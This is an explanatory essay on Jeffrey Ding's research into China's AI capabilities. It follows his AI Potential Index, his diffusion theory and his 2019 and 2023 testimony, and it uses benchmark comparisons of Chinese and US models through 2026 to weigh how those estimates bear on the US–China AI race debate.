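# Jeffrey Ding's research and the Western debate about a US–China AI race

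## 2017 to 2019: the first estimates of China's AI capabilities and who used them

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how China develops and uses artificial intelligence. Since 2018 he has argued that Western accounts overrate China's AI capabilities, and from 2020 he developed a theory that the spread of a technology through an economy matters more than who invents it. Both arguments count against the race narrative, the claim that the US and China are competing to reach AI supremacy first and that coming second would be disastrous. People who accept that claim have a reason to prefer speed to caution. That reason was much weaker if China was far behind, as Ding first estimated.

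### The 2017 plan and the case for a Chinese lead

Much of the Western alarm goes back to the "New Generation AI Development Plan", which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) translated the plan and put it in context. The plan called for China's AI industry to be "in line" with the most advanced countries by 2020 and "world-leading" in some fields by 2025, and for China to be the world's "primary" AI innovation centre by 2030. The core industry's gross output was to pass 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) by 2030. One market research firm expected about 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years.

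Two professors who had advised on the plan traced its urgency to March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They called the match a "Sputnik moment" for China. Within a couple of years, Americans were using the same phrase about Chinese AI, and press reports of an "AI arms race" became more common.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business in China, gave the best-known argument that China could overtake the US. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he argued that the big discovery, deep learning, had already been made and that the contest was now about implementation. He thought implementation depended less on a few brilliant researchers than on plenty of data, aggressive entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government, and that China was strong in all four. In a 2017 report, he and the analyst Paul Triolo had already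 pointed to China's mobile users and to Chinese consumers making fifty times as many mobile payments as Americans.

Lee argues that data outweighs China's weaknesses elsewhere and that implementation matters more than discovery. Ding quantified the first claim in 2018 and turned to the second only later.

### A graduate student with a newsletter

Ding, who grew up in Iowa, was then a Rhodes scholar working on a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He was also the China lead of the Governance of AI Program at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a group that researched risks to humanity's long-term future. The programme later became the independent organisation GovAI. Ding went on to a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford and then to George Washington University.

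In early 2018 Ding started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of his own translations of Chinese writing on AI. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) explained that he did so because Chinese outlets translated and analysed a DeepMind breakthrough or a Western policy report within a day or two, while very little Chinese writing was translated for Western readers. On a McKinsey Global Institute podcast, where the newsletter was described as influential, Anna Bernasek compared the situation to a one-way mirror.

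Ding translated a wide range of material. *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* contained translated texts on firms such as Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. *The Bostrom of China?* was a whole issue devoted to an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Other pieces dealt directly with China's AI capabilities. In one, the investor Li Guofei, who had interviewed insiders at Tencent, one of the supposed AI giants, reported that the company's customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as private property. The department responsible for the advertising algorithms of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li said that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on algorithms.

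That helps correct any argument that infers Chinese AI power directly from the number of Chinese phone users. But it is one essay about one company, and a translator who suspects hype may notice such essays sooner than others. Still, readers could now check claims about Chinese AI against what people in China were writing. The newsletter had more than 4,000 subscribers by June 2019 and more than 12,000 by February 2023, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. It was still running in 2026 and had published more than 350 issues.

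### Four myths and one index

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, disputed four beliefs that Ding called myths, two of them about how China makes policy. Ding argued that China's AI push began before the State Council's 2017 plan, citing earlier national programmes and local ones such as the city of Tianjin's $5 billion AI fund, announced a month before the plan. He also described ministries competing for control of AI policy rather than carrying out a single top-down strategy. An earlier plan had made four agencies responsible for advancing the AI industry, but the 2017 plan named only the Ministry of Science and Technology, and within months a rival ministry published its own action plan.

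Ding also called it a myth that China had little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety, though his evidence on this point was thinner. He cited a book from Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, and a seminar where legal scholars disagreed about how much to worry. But he also reported that only one of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI worked at a Chinese institution, as did just three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. This evidence supports little more than his own description of such discussion as "emerging".

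Ding built the AI Potential Index (AIPI) to address the remaining myth, that China was winning. The index estimates a country's share of world AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He split capability into four drivers and looked for measures of each that he could express as a share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four driver scores.

| Driver | Measures, as shares of the world total (China / US) | China | US |
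|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 (4% / 50%); financing for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip, 2017 (7.6% / 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20% / 5.5%) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1% / 26.2%); presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5% / 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 (23% / 42%); investment, 2012–2016 (6.6% / 43.4%); equity funding for start-ups, 2017 (48% / 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |

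China's score is (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9)/4 = 17, and the US score is (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1)/4 = 33. People repeated the resulting finding that China had about half of America's AI capability.

The index also let Ding test the view that data is decisive, which he took from Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu. Suppose data matters more than the equal weights allow. Multiply the data score by some factor x, divide the other three scores by x, and ask when the two countries draw level:

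20x + (5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9)/x = 5.5x + (46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1)/x

This reduces to 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.25 and x about 2.29. Since the data score is multiplied by x and the others are divided by x, the weight of data relative to each other driver is x², or a little over five. Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates his result. Data would have to make up nearly two thirds of the index's total weight before China caught up.

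Ding called his estimate a first cut and said the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the figures themselves. His finding that China scored about half as high as the US holds up fairly well when some of his choices are changed. A second source he had for investment put China's share of the world total at 33 per cent instead of 6.6, and the US share at 51 per cent. Using those figures changes the scores to about 19 for China and 33 for the US. Another survey, with a stricter definition of an AI expert, placed 2 per cent of the world's experts in China and 41 per cent in the US. Using it for the talent measure gives scores of roughly 16 and 34.

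The data driver is much less reliable. Counting mobile users comes close to counting people, and it leaves out how much each user does on the phone, which Lee and Triolo stressed. If China had 50 per cent of the relevant data and the US 1 per cent, matching Lee and Triolo's fifty-to-one ratio for payments, data would need only about one and a half times the weight of each other driver to bring China level with the US. So the test refutes the "data is decisive" view only if one accepts mobile users as the measure of data.

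Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made a better objection to that view in 2019. She argued that the usefulness of data depends on the application. Purchase histories help companies predict purchases but not build self-driving cars, so a large stock of Chinese consumer data mostly helps Chinese companies sell to Chinese consumers.

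The other proxies have problems too. Semiconductor production in 2015 covers every kind of chip, most of it irrelevant to AI, and FPGAs played only a minor part in AI. Four of America's ten leading chip-makers specialised in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that mattered for training AI, but none of China's ten did, so the hardware score may well have overstated China's capabilities. The drivers had equal weights by default, because a survey of AI experts had found no agreement on which matters most. An average over several years also mostly hides rapid changes, such as the rise in China's share of global funding for AI start-ups from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

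The larger limitation is that the table measures only resources. It doesn't show what Chinese systems could do or how widely Chinese firms used them, so it doesn't directly test Lee's second claim, which was about use.

### The 2019 testimony

In June 2019 Ding testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body Congress created to examine the security implications of trade with China. The hearing record, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), contains his fullest early statement on China's AI capabilities. He named Lee's book as an example of the hype he was answering. This time he omitted the single score and argued that "AI" had become too vague a term to support any overall ranking, since it covered everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms. He called this the "AI abstraction problem". His clearest example was a 2018 paper in which a House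 of Representatives subcommittee warned that China's investment in AI threatened American leadership, citing only China's total research and development spending across all fields.

Ding's solution was to break AI capability down in three ways. One separated scientific inputs, such as talent and money, from outputs, such as patents and papers. China led in the volume of outputs but trailed in their quality. Its patent office had received the most first filings in AI since 2014, but applicants sought patents abroad for only 4 per cent of those inventions, compared with 32 per cent for inventions first filed in the US and 40 per cent for those first filed in Japan. China had published more AI papers than the US since 2006, but its 2016 papers received 15 per cent fewer citations than the world average, while American papers received 83 per cent more.

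There was the same split in talent. Tencent's researchers counted 39,200 AI workers in China and 78,700 in the US. Ding had listed these people in his index as "experts". He now called them "practitioners", able to apply existing tools, and kept "experts" for those who drive fundamental research. The 2 and 41 per cent figures applied to this narrower group. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing likewise ranked China second for its talent pool and sixth for top talent.

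Ding also compared the two countries at each layer of the industry, from basic tools to finished products. Chinese start-ups were doing well in the layers near finished products. The bottom layer was the open-source software that developers everywhere use to build AI. The main developers were in the US for 66 per cent of these projects and in China for 13 per cent. These figures came from a Chinese government white paper that Ding had translated for ChinAI, so he could not be accused of relying on Americans who talked up their own industry. But Baidu and Huawei contributed to the white paper, and companies that want state support for open-source software have a motive to emphasise national weakness.

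Ding's last comparison was by subfield. China was ahead in facial recognition, with 900 patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 in the US. America led in self-driving vehicles and, Ding argued, in military uses. Between 2003 and 2015 it had filed more than 700 patents that mentioned "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract, against fewer than 100 in China. The military comparison is weak because, as Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military who sat on the same panel, observed, military research in China is far more opaque and shows up less readily in patents. Ding and Kania both denied that they disagreed. Toner, the third witness, tried to reconcile their views by saying that Ding had studied what China could do now and Kania what it hoped to do.

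Given the American lead, Ding called keeping the status quo "a defensible policy option". If Congress wanted to act, he suggested, it could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had closed in 1995, and help start-ups turn research into products. He also asked agencies to plan for accidents and for losing control over AI technologies, and not to treat supremacy over China as the only goal.

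When a commissioner, Roy Kamphausen, in effect asked Ding to argue the other side, he gave two answers. The first was that a shift in technology, such as the move to custom AI chips, can let laggards jump ahead. The second was that perhaps "we focus too much on invention and innovation" and too little on diffusion, in which case the US might keep inventing while China put the inventions to use faster. This was Lee's second claim, and Ding had little data to counter it. He said he expected America to do better at "sustainable diffusion", partly by preventing accidents that would damage public trust in the technology. His later work on diffusion starts from this lack of data.

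### Who used the work before 2020

Evidence of influence varies in strength. A citation is the weakest, because people cite work they have only skimmed or that they reject. An invitation to testify is stronger, because it shows that officials thought someone worth hearing. It means more when other people use a concept in their own reasoning, and more again when an institution adopts a recommendation. The strongest evidence is a record showing that someone made a different decision because of the work.

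Almost everything from these years falls into the two lowest grades. MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post covered the 2018 report, according to GovAI's page for *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen 2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, thanked Ding, Kania and several others for translating Chinese documents. *Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues 2020), a GovAI reading list on China and AI, recommended the testimony for its treatment of the "AI abstraction problem", but Ding was the list's first author.

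Ding's closest allies were people he already knew. In November 2018 he, Toner and Remco Zwetsloot wrote "Beyond the AI Arms Race" for *Foreign Affairs*, which warned against zero-sum thinking about America and China. Toner had been an affiliate of the Oxford programme while living in Beijing, and both she and Kania had commented on the 2018 report. The panel that Ding, Toner and Kania shared in Washington is therefore weaker evidence that the ideas had spread than it would be if they had been strangers. His message was also not always reported accurately. CSET's short notice about the hearing, *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, credited him with highlighting China's "comparative success in adopting business applications of AI", but he had told the Commission that the US held a decisive advantage in many of them.

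Effective altruists were another early audience. They try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Re-deciphering China's AI dream*, a talk at the movement's 2019 conference in London, Ding drew on more than 70 issues of the newsletter. He also gave interviews to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the movement, and to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. These appearances brought his estimates to people who would later write about AI strategy, but they are not evidence that anyone changed their views.

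The Commission published its annual report in November 2019, five months after hearing Ding testify at length. As TechNode (2019) summarised it, the report described China as prioritising AI for economic disruption and "rapid changes in military capabilities", with strategists looking for American vulnerabilities to exploit. That is much closer to Kania's testimony than to Ding's. Another government commission, on artificial intelligence, reported the same month, and Fortune (2019) opened its story by remarking that China's technology strides were "clearly on the U.S. tech world's mind".

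## 2020 to 2024: the diffusion theory and the claim that Chinese language models were years behind

### The forecasts Ding was answering

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, helped produce two of the most prominent American assessments of Chinese AI in these years. He wrote *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt 2020) with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, and he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI policy.

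Allison and Schmidt forecast that the US would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then catch up and quickly pass it. They compared the two countries in six areas: consumer products, financial markets, research and patents, international competitions, talent, and the laws and attitudes that help or hinder AI. Tencent's WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the US. Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American start-ups received 40%. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the US that year, and it produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the US. But Allison and Schmidt expected the US to stay ahead for a decade in business software, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing.

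Allison and Schmidt relied on Kai-Fu Lee, who had guided Allison around Beijing's technology district. Like Lee, they thought an "era of implementation" would favour China because it had the most data. They also cited Ding's 2019 testimony for the targets in China's 2017 plan, but reached almost the opposite conclusion from his.

The Commission was more cautious. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, it granted that the leading indexes generally put the US ahead. But it thought the gap was closing quickly and gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within the decade. It wanted a regular dialogue with China and a new White House council, chaired by the vice president, to run a national technology strategy. In their letter accompanying the report, the chair and vice chair called China an AI peer in many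 areas.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024), Ding criticized both assessments as "innovation-centric", meaning that they focused on which country would produce the next breakthrough. He made the same criticism of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford scholars on his own side of the argument, who had predicted that China would fall short because it could not generate foundational innovations.

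The label fits the Commission better than it fits Allison and Schmidt, who cite the number of people who pay with WeChat and refer to an "era of implementation," both of which concern use. Ding's disagreement with them is narrower. He doubts that success with consumer apps is a good guide to whether factories and small businesses will adopt AI.

### How the theory works

Ding set out his alternative most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Princeton University Press published in 2024. His argument starts with general-purpose technologies, which economists recognise by their long run of improvements, their spread into many sectors, and their need for further inventions in the sectors that use them. Electric vehicles don't qualify, because they serve one purpose. Improvements in them do little to advance AI, although AI may transform how companies make them.

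Such a technology raises productivity only slowly. In the podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (The New Bazaar 2024), Ding gave the example of electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor, and they gained little. The gains came once they gave each machine its own power and rearranged the whole factory floor. Ding expects AI to take decades to show its full economic effect for similar reasons.

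Ding emphasizes skills because somebody has to work out these changes in every trade. He writes in the book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineering disciplines turn one firm's solution into a standard practice that other people can learn, so a company can adopt the technology without employing anyone brilliant.

The last step in the theory links adoption to power. In a field as broad as electricity or AI, no country can keep all the breakthroughs to itself. In his testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023), Ding cited an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity gains in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. If rivals can draw on much the same inventions, the country that uses them most widely should grow faster for longer.

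The usual alternative theory is that a country rises by dominating a new leading industry, so one should watch which country introduces the major innovations and which wins the largest share of the world market. Ding tests both theories on past industrial revolutions, including America's rise between 1870 and 1914.

Ding attributes America's rise in that period to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, rather than to dominance of the glamorous new industries, chemicals and electricity. America was sending its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, and Ding says it was not at the scientific frontier. Accurate machine tools let a factory make parts so alike that each would fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. American firms adapted these methods in almost every branch of industry. Ding argues that they could do this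 because America trained a wider base of mechanical engineers, and that this helped it sustain faster growth than Britain or Germany.

The case undermines the idea that scientific leadership is necessary, but it is weaker evidence that engineers were the cause. America also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and growing industries create demand for engineers as well as benefiting from them.

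Ding's modern example is Japan. Its companies led the world in consumer electronics and cars in the 1980s, but the country was slower than the US to computerise the rest of its economy, especially services, and never overtook it. But Ding also says that Japan rose from about 30 per cent of American productivity to within 5 per cent of it. A country can apparently come very close to the leader without adopting the key technology as well. Japan's example would therefore reassure Americans who worry about being overtaken, but not those who worry about a rival of nearly equal strength.

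Two features of AI could also break the historical pattern. If AI systems speed up AI research, adoption might be much faster than it was for electricity. Ding called this a reasonable view but thought that companies would still have to reorganise themselves and supervise the systems. And if people can direct AI in ordinary language, engineers may matter less. Ding accepted that adoption might become "more of just an effective communication exercise", which would remove much of the reason for measuring a country's prospects by its engineering schools.

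### The case that China has a diffusion deficit

Ding uses the Soviet Union as his example of a diffusion deficit. It could produce breakthroughs but was much worse at spreading them through its economy, so analysts who judged it by its breakthroughs overestimated its scientific and technological power. People who use the phrase "Sputnik moment" similarly assume that the country that makes a breakthrough is the one to fear.

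In a 2023 paper in the *Review of International Political Economy*, and before the Senate committee that September, Ding argued that China had the same problem. He took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries, and sorted its indicators into two groups. One group measured innovation capacity, with indicators such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three firms. The other measured diffusion capacity, with indicators such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group and added evidence from other sources.

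| Measure | Date of data | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation capacity | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion capacity | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities meeting Ding's standard for AI training | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
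| AI papers written jointly by academic and industry researchers | 2015–19 | Less than half the US number | Most in the world |

China ranks about two places below the US on innovation and about twenty below it on diffusion. The US also ranks fifteen places lower on diffusion than on innovation. This may partly reflect the choice of indicators, since those that cover only a country's top three universities or firms favour large countries. China's drop is more than twice as big, though, so country size probably doesn't explain all of it. The exact size of the gap depends on how Ding sorted the indicators.

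The university figures have a different weakness. A university met the standard if it employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. Ding wanted a check on quality because raw counts of graduates, like Allison and Schmidt's, can include many who were poorly taught. But conference papers measure research, while the theory concerns ordinary engineers, and someone who has never published at a top conference may teach them well. The measure also counts universities rather than students. The joint papers have a similar problem, because they show that researchers work together, not that companies use the results.

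Cloud computing is closer to what the theory is about, since many firms will get AI through cloud services. Ding attributed China's low figure to censorship and rules on where data must be stored, which cut small firms off from foreign services, and to large state-owned companies' wariness of handing their data to an outside provider. These policies could persist, but a government that wants faster adoption can also change them.

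The more general problem is that the data are old. Every figure in the table predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the cloud figure was five years old when the senators heard it. The table shows how well China had spread earlier technologies. Ding infers that the same institutions will spread AI no faster, which is a sensible starting guess but isn't based on observing AI adoption. He also acknowledged large exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail.

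China's productivity record fits the argument. Ding cited estimates that growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell from 2.8 per cent in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after. But he blamed the slowdown on inefficient infrastructure spending and noted that productivity growth had slowed in other countries too.

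Ding told the senators at the start that his argument concerned long-run economic growth. He said it might be right to put innovation first for military power, national prestige or control of supply chains. Even there he thought diffusion mattered somewhat, because a military can field an advanced system long before most of its units have it. This is a large concession in a debate about a race, because many people who accept the race narrative fear a military advantage or the first AGI more than slower growth, and the diffusion theory is much less relevant to those fears.

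He advised against overhyping China and recommended reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, as he had suggested in 2019, and spending money on adoption, including support for community colleges that train AI workers and centres that help small businesses use the technology. To show how little attention diffusion received, he noted that a 2022 report by the same committee used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never used "diffusion" or "adoption". However, the report assessed a counterintelligence agency, so it would naturally focus on technology that others might steal.

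### Twenty-six Chinese models

While working on diffusion, Ding also returned to the question of how good Chinese AI was. In April 2023, he and the political scientist Jenny Xiao published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao 2023). They studied 26 large models that Chinese laboratories had released between 2020 and 2022. Most were language models, and most of the others handled images or video. Ding and Xiao also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories.

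Ding and Xiao concluded from model sizes and test results that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, while Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion and Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, had 245 billion. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

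Parameter count is a poor measure of the gap, as Ding and Xiao partly recognised. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei's team stopped training early and used only about a fifth as much computation. The first model in the survey with a reported training run as large as GPT-3's was Yuan 1.0, released seventeen months later, in October 2021. That delay is a rough measure of the gap between frontier models in training computation, but not in what they could do.

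The survey also documented China's dependence on American chips. Only three of the 26 papers stated that the developers had trained without Nvidia graphics processors. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but cut this to 35. Ding and Xiao took this as evidence that limited computing power was holding some models back.

### "Years, not months"

Two months later Ding and Xiao joined Helen Toner of CSET to write *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023) for *Foreign Affairs*. They concluded that in large language models China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. Taken literally, that meant the best Chinese models of June 2023 were about as good as American models from mid-2021 or earlier.

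This is hard to reconcile with "not far behind". The survey covered models released up to November 2022, so it mostly missed ChatGPT and missed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The best American models had improved since the survey, which may explain some of the difference. But the survey did not test Chinese models against GPT-4, so it cannot show that they were years behind it. In the 2024 podcast interview, Ding recalled that the study of 26 models had shown them to be "still pretty far behind", which is not what he and Xiao had written.

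The article's other evidence was mostly individual disappointments. Journalists had admired WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the total came from adding several models together. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation. These examples weaken particular claims, but they don't measure a gap in years, and Toner, Xiao and Ding named no test that could.

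They had better evidence for why China might struggle. China's chip industry was several generations behind, and among the models they had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. But Chinese laboratories could still legally rent advanced American chips through cloud providers. Good training text was also scarcer in Chinese than in English, as Ding told the Senate, but laboratories could get around this by training on both languages. By December 2024 Ding thought the data problem had faded somewhat.

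Censorship was a more distinctive obstacle. Developers had only crude ways of controlling what a model would say, and a mistake about a forbidden topic could have severe consequences. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. That risk gives a company good reason to release a chatbot late or make it evasive, but it is less clear that it stops the company from training a capable model.

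The last reason was that Chinese laboratories relied on foreign breakthroughs. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. This reliance is a reason to doubt that China would take the lead, but a follower can stay very close behind. The argument also fits awkwardly with the diffusion theory, in which absorbing other countries' inventions is a strength. Their article was about who could build the best language model, which made it an innovation-centric assessment by Ding's own definition.

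### The argument over regulation

The length of the gap mattered because Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, said the same month that America had to "move fastest". Schmidt had already claimed in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

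Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that China was too far behind to surge ahead and that it already regulated AI more strictly than America did. Rules that took effect in January 2023 made providers responsible for dispelling "rumors" that people spread with their products. A draft from April would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the whole internet. They compared the fear of China to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, which turned out not to exist. They wanted Congress to give legal force to safeguards the federal government had already drafted as guidance, but they did not ask for a pause.

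Their argument about Chinese regulation was the stronger of the two, since anyone could read the rules and Schmidt's remark was plainly out of date. It weakened somewhat when the Chinese government later relaxed part of the draft, as Ding acknowledged in 2024. The argument from China's lag depended on how much delay a policy would cause. A six-month pause would use up a six-month lead, but not a lead of two or three years. Modest rules on testing or transparency would not erase the lead in either case. The case for a pause therefore depended far more on the lag being "years, not months" than did the case for the kind of law that the article recommended.

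Others reasoned similarly. *Regulate or Compete?*, a post on an online forum, concluded that the American lead and the risks from AI were both large enough to justify guardrails, "even if it stifles innovation". In September Ding made the argument to the Senate committee, saying claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

Opponents looked at where China was heading. About a year after the call for a moratorium, Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that China had been pressing ahead while American activists asked for a halt. He wrote that China's spending on generative AI was set to reach 33 per cent of the world's AI investment by 2027, up from 4.6 per cent in 2022. A spending forecast doesn't show that Chinese models were good or contradict a claim about where they stood in June 2023. But "years, not months"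 described only the size of the gap, and because regulation lasts for years, the speed at which a rival is catching up matters too.

In 2024 Ding wrote that some Chinese models now beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks, but he emphasised adoption instead. He cited Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, which had found an "impassable chasm" between building large models and using them. It reported that many companies did not really use the models, which performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks and cost a lot to adapt. Ding added that the problem was not unique to China. In a six-country survey that April, only 7 per cent of American respondents and 1 per cent of Japanese ones used ChatGPT every day. The survey did not cover China, so it could not show whether adoption was lower there.

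## 2025 and 2026: how the capability estimates held up after DeepSeek

By 2024 Ding was writing more about adoption than about the quality of Chinese models. Then DeepSeek, a company few Westerners had heard of, made model quality the main subject again.

### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released two open-weight language models, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by giving V3 many problems whose solutions could be checked, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarding it for correct answers. The model learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

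Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, reported that even China's AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, attributed the Nasdaq share index's 3 per cent fall on 27 January to DeepSeek's ability to compete with OpenAI "at a fraction of OpenAI's budget". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", the phrase Chinese advisers had used about AlphaGo.

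Much of the shock came from one number, $5.6 million, which many people took for the full cost of matching OpenAI. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That covers V3's final training run but leaves out the earlier research and experiments, as the report states. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the extra training for R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000. The final run was still cheap for such a good model, but its cost isn't comparable to an American laboratory's total spending.

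The other reason for the shock was that the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. GZERO Media described DeepSeek's success as an affront to those controls. But the H800 was an American chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and Washington banned its sale to China a year later. V3 therefore showed how much a Chinese laboratory could do with somewhat weakened American chips, but it did not show that the laboratory could do without them.

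### How long Chinese laboratories took to catch up

The frontier gap depends heavily on which models and which test one picks. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 solved about 80 per cent of the problems, compared with about 45 per cent for o1-preview. An early version of R1 had already beaten o1-preview on this test in November, 69 days after o1-preview's release. The full version of o1, which R1 roughly equalled, came out on 5 December, only 46 days before R1. All three gaps are months rather than years, but the longest is nearly three times the shortest.

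A similar calculation for 2026 gives a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released 187 days (6.1 months) earlier, on 11 December 2025. The longer gap doesn't show that China has slipped back since R1, because the first example uses one mathematics competition and the second combines tests from several fields.

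Series that use the same kind of test throughout give a better measure of the trend. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed on hacking tasks. The Decoder reported a longer series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and BestHub, a technology site, described an index that combined seven tests.

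| Models | Test | Frontier gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | The Decoder |
| Chinese models in mid-2025 | Index of seven tests | Under 3 months | BestHub |
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
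| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The company with the best Chinese model changed several times. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI rated it the best Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took the lead among Chinese models in April 2026, then GLM-5.2 did in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and by August ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

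### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best case for comparing methods, because several people estimated its lag behind the frontier at about the same time. DeepSeek's paper put the lag at "3 to 6 months", though ChinaTalk suspected a longer lag in *DeepSeek V4*. CAISI (2026) found that V4 looked about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's own tests.

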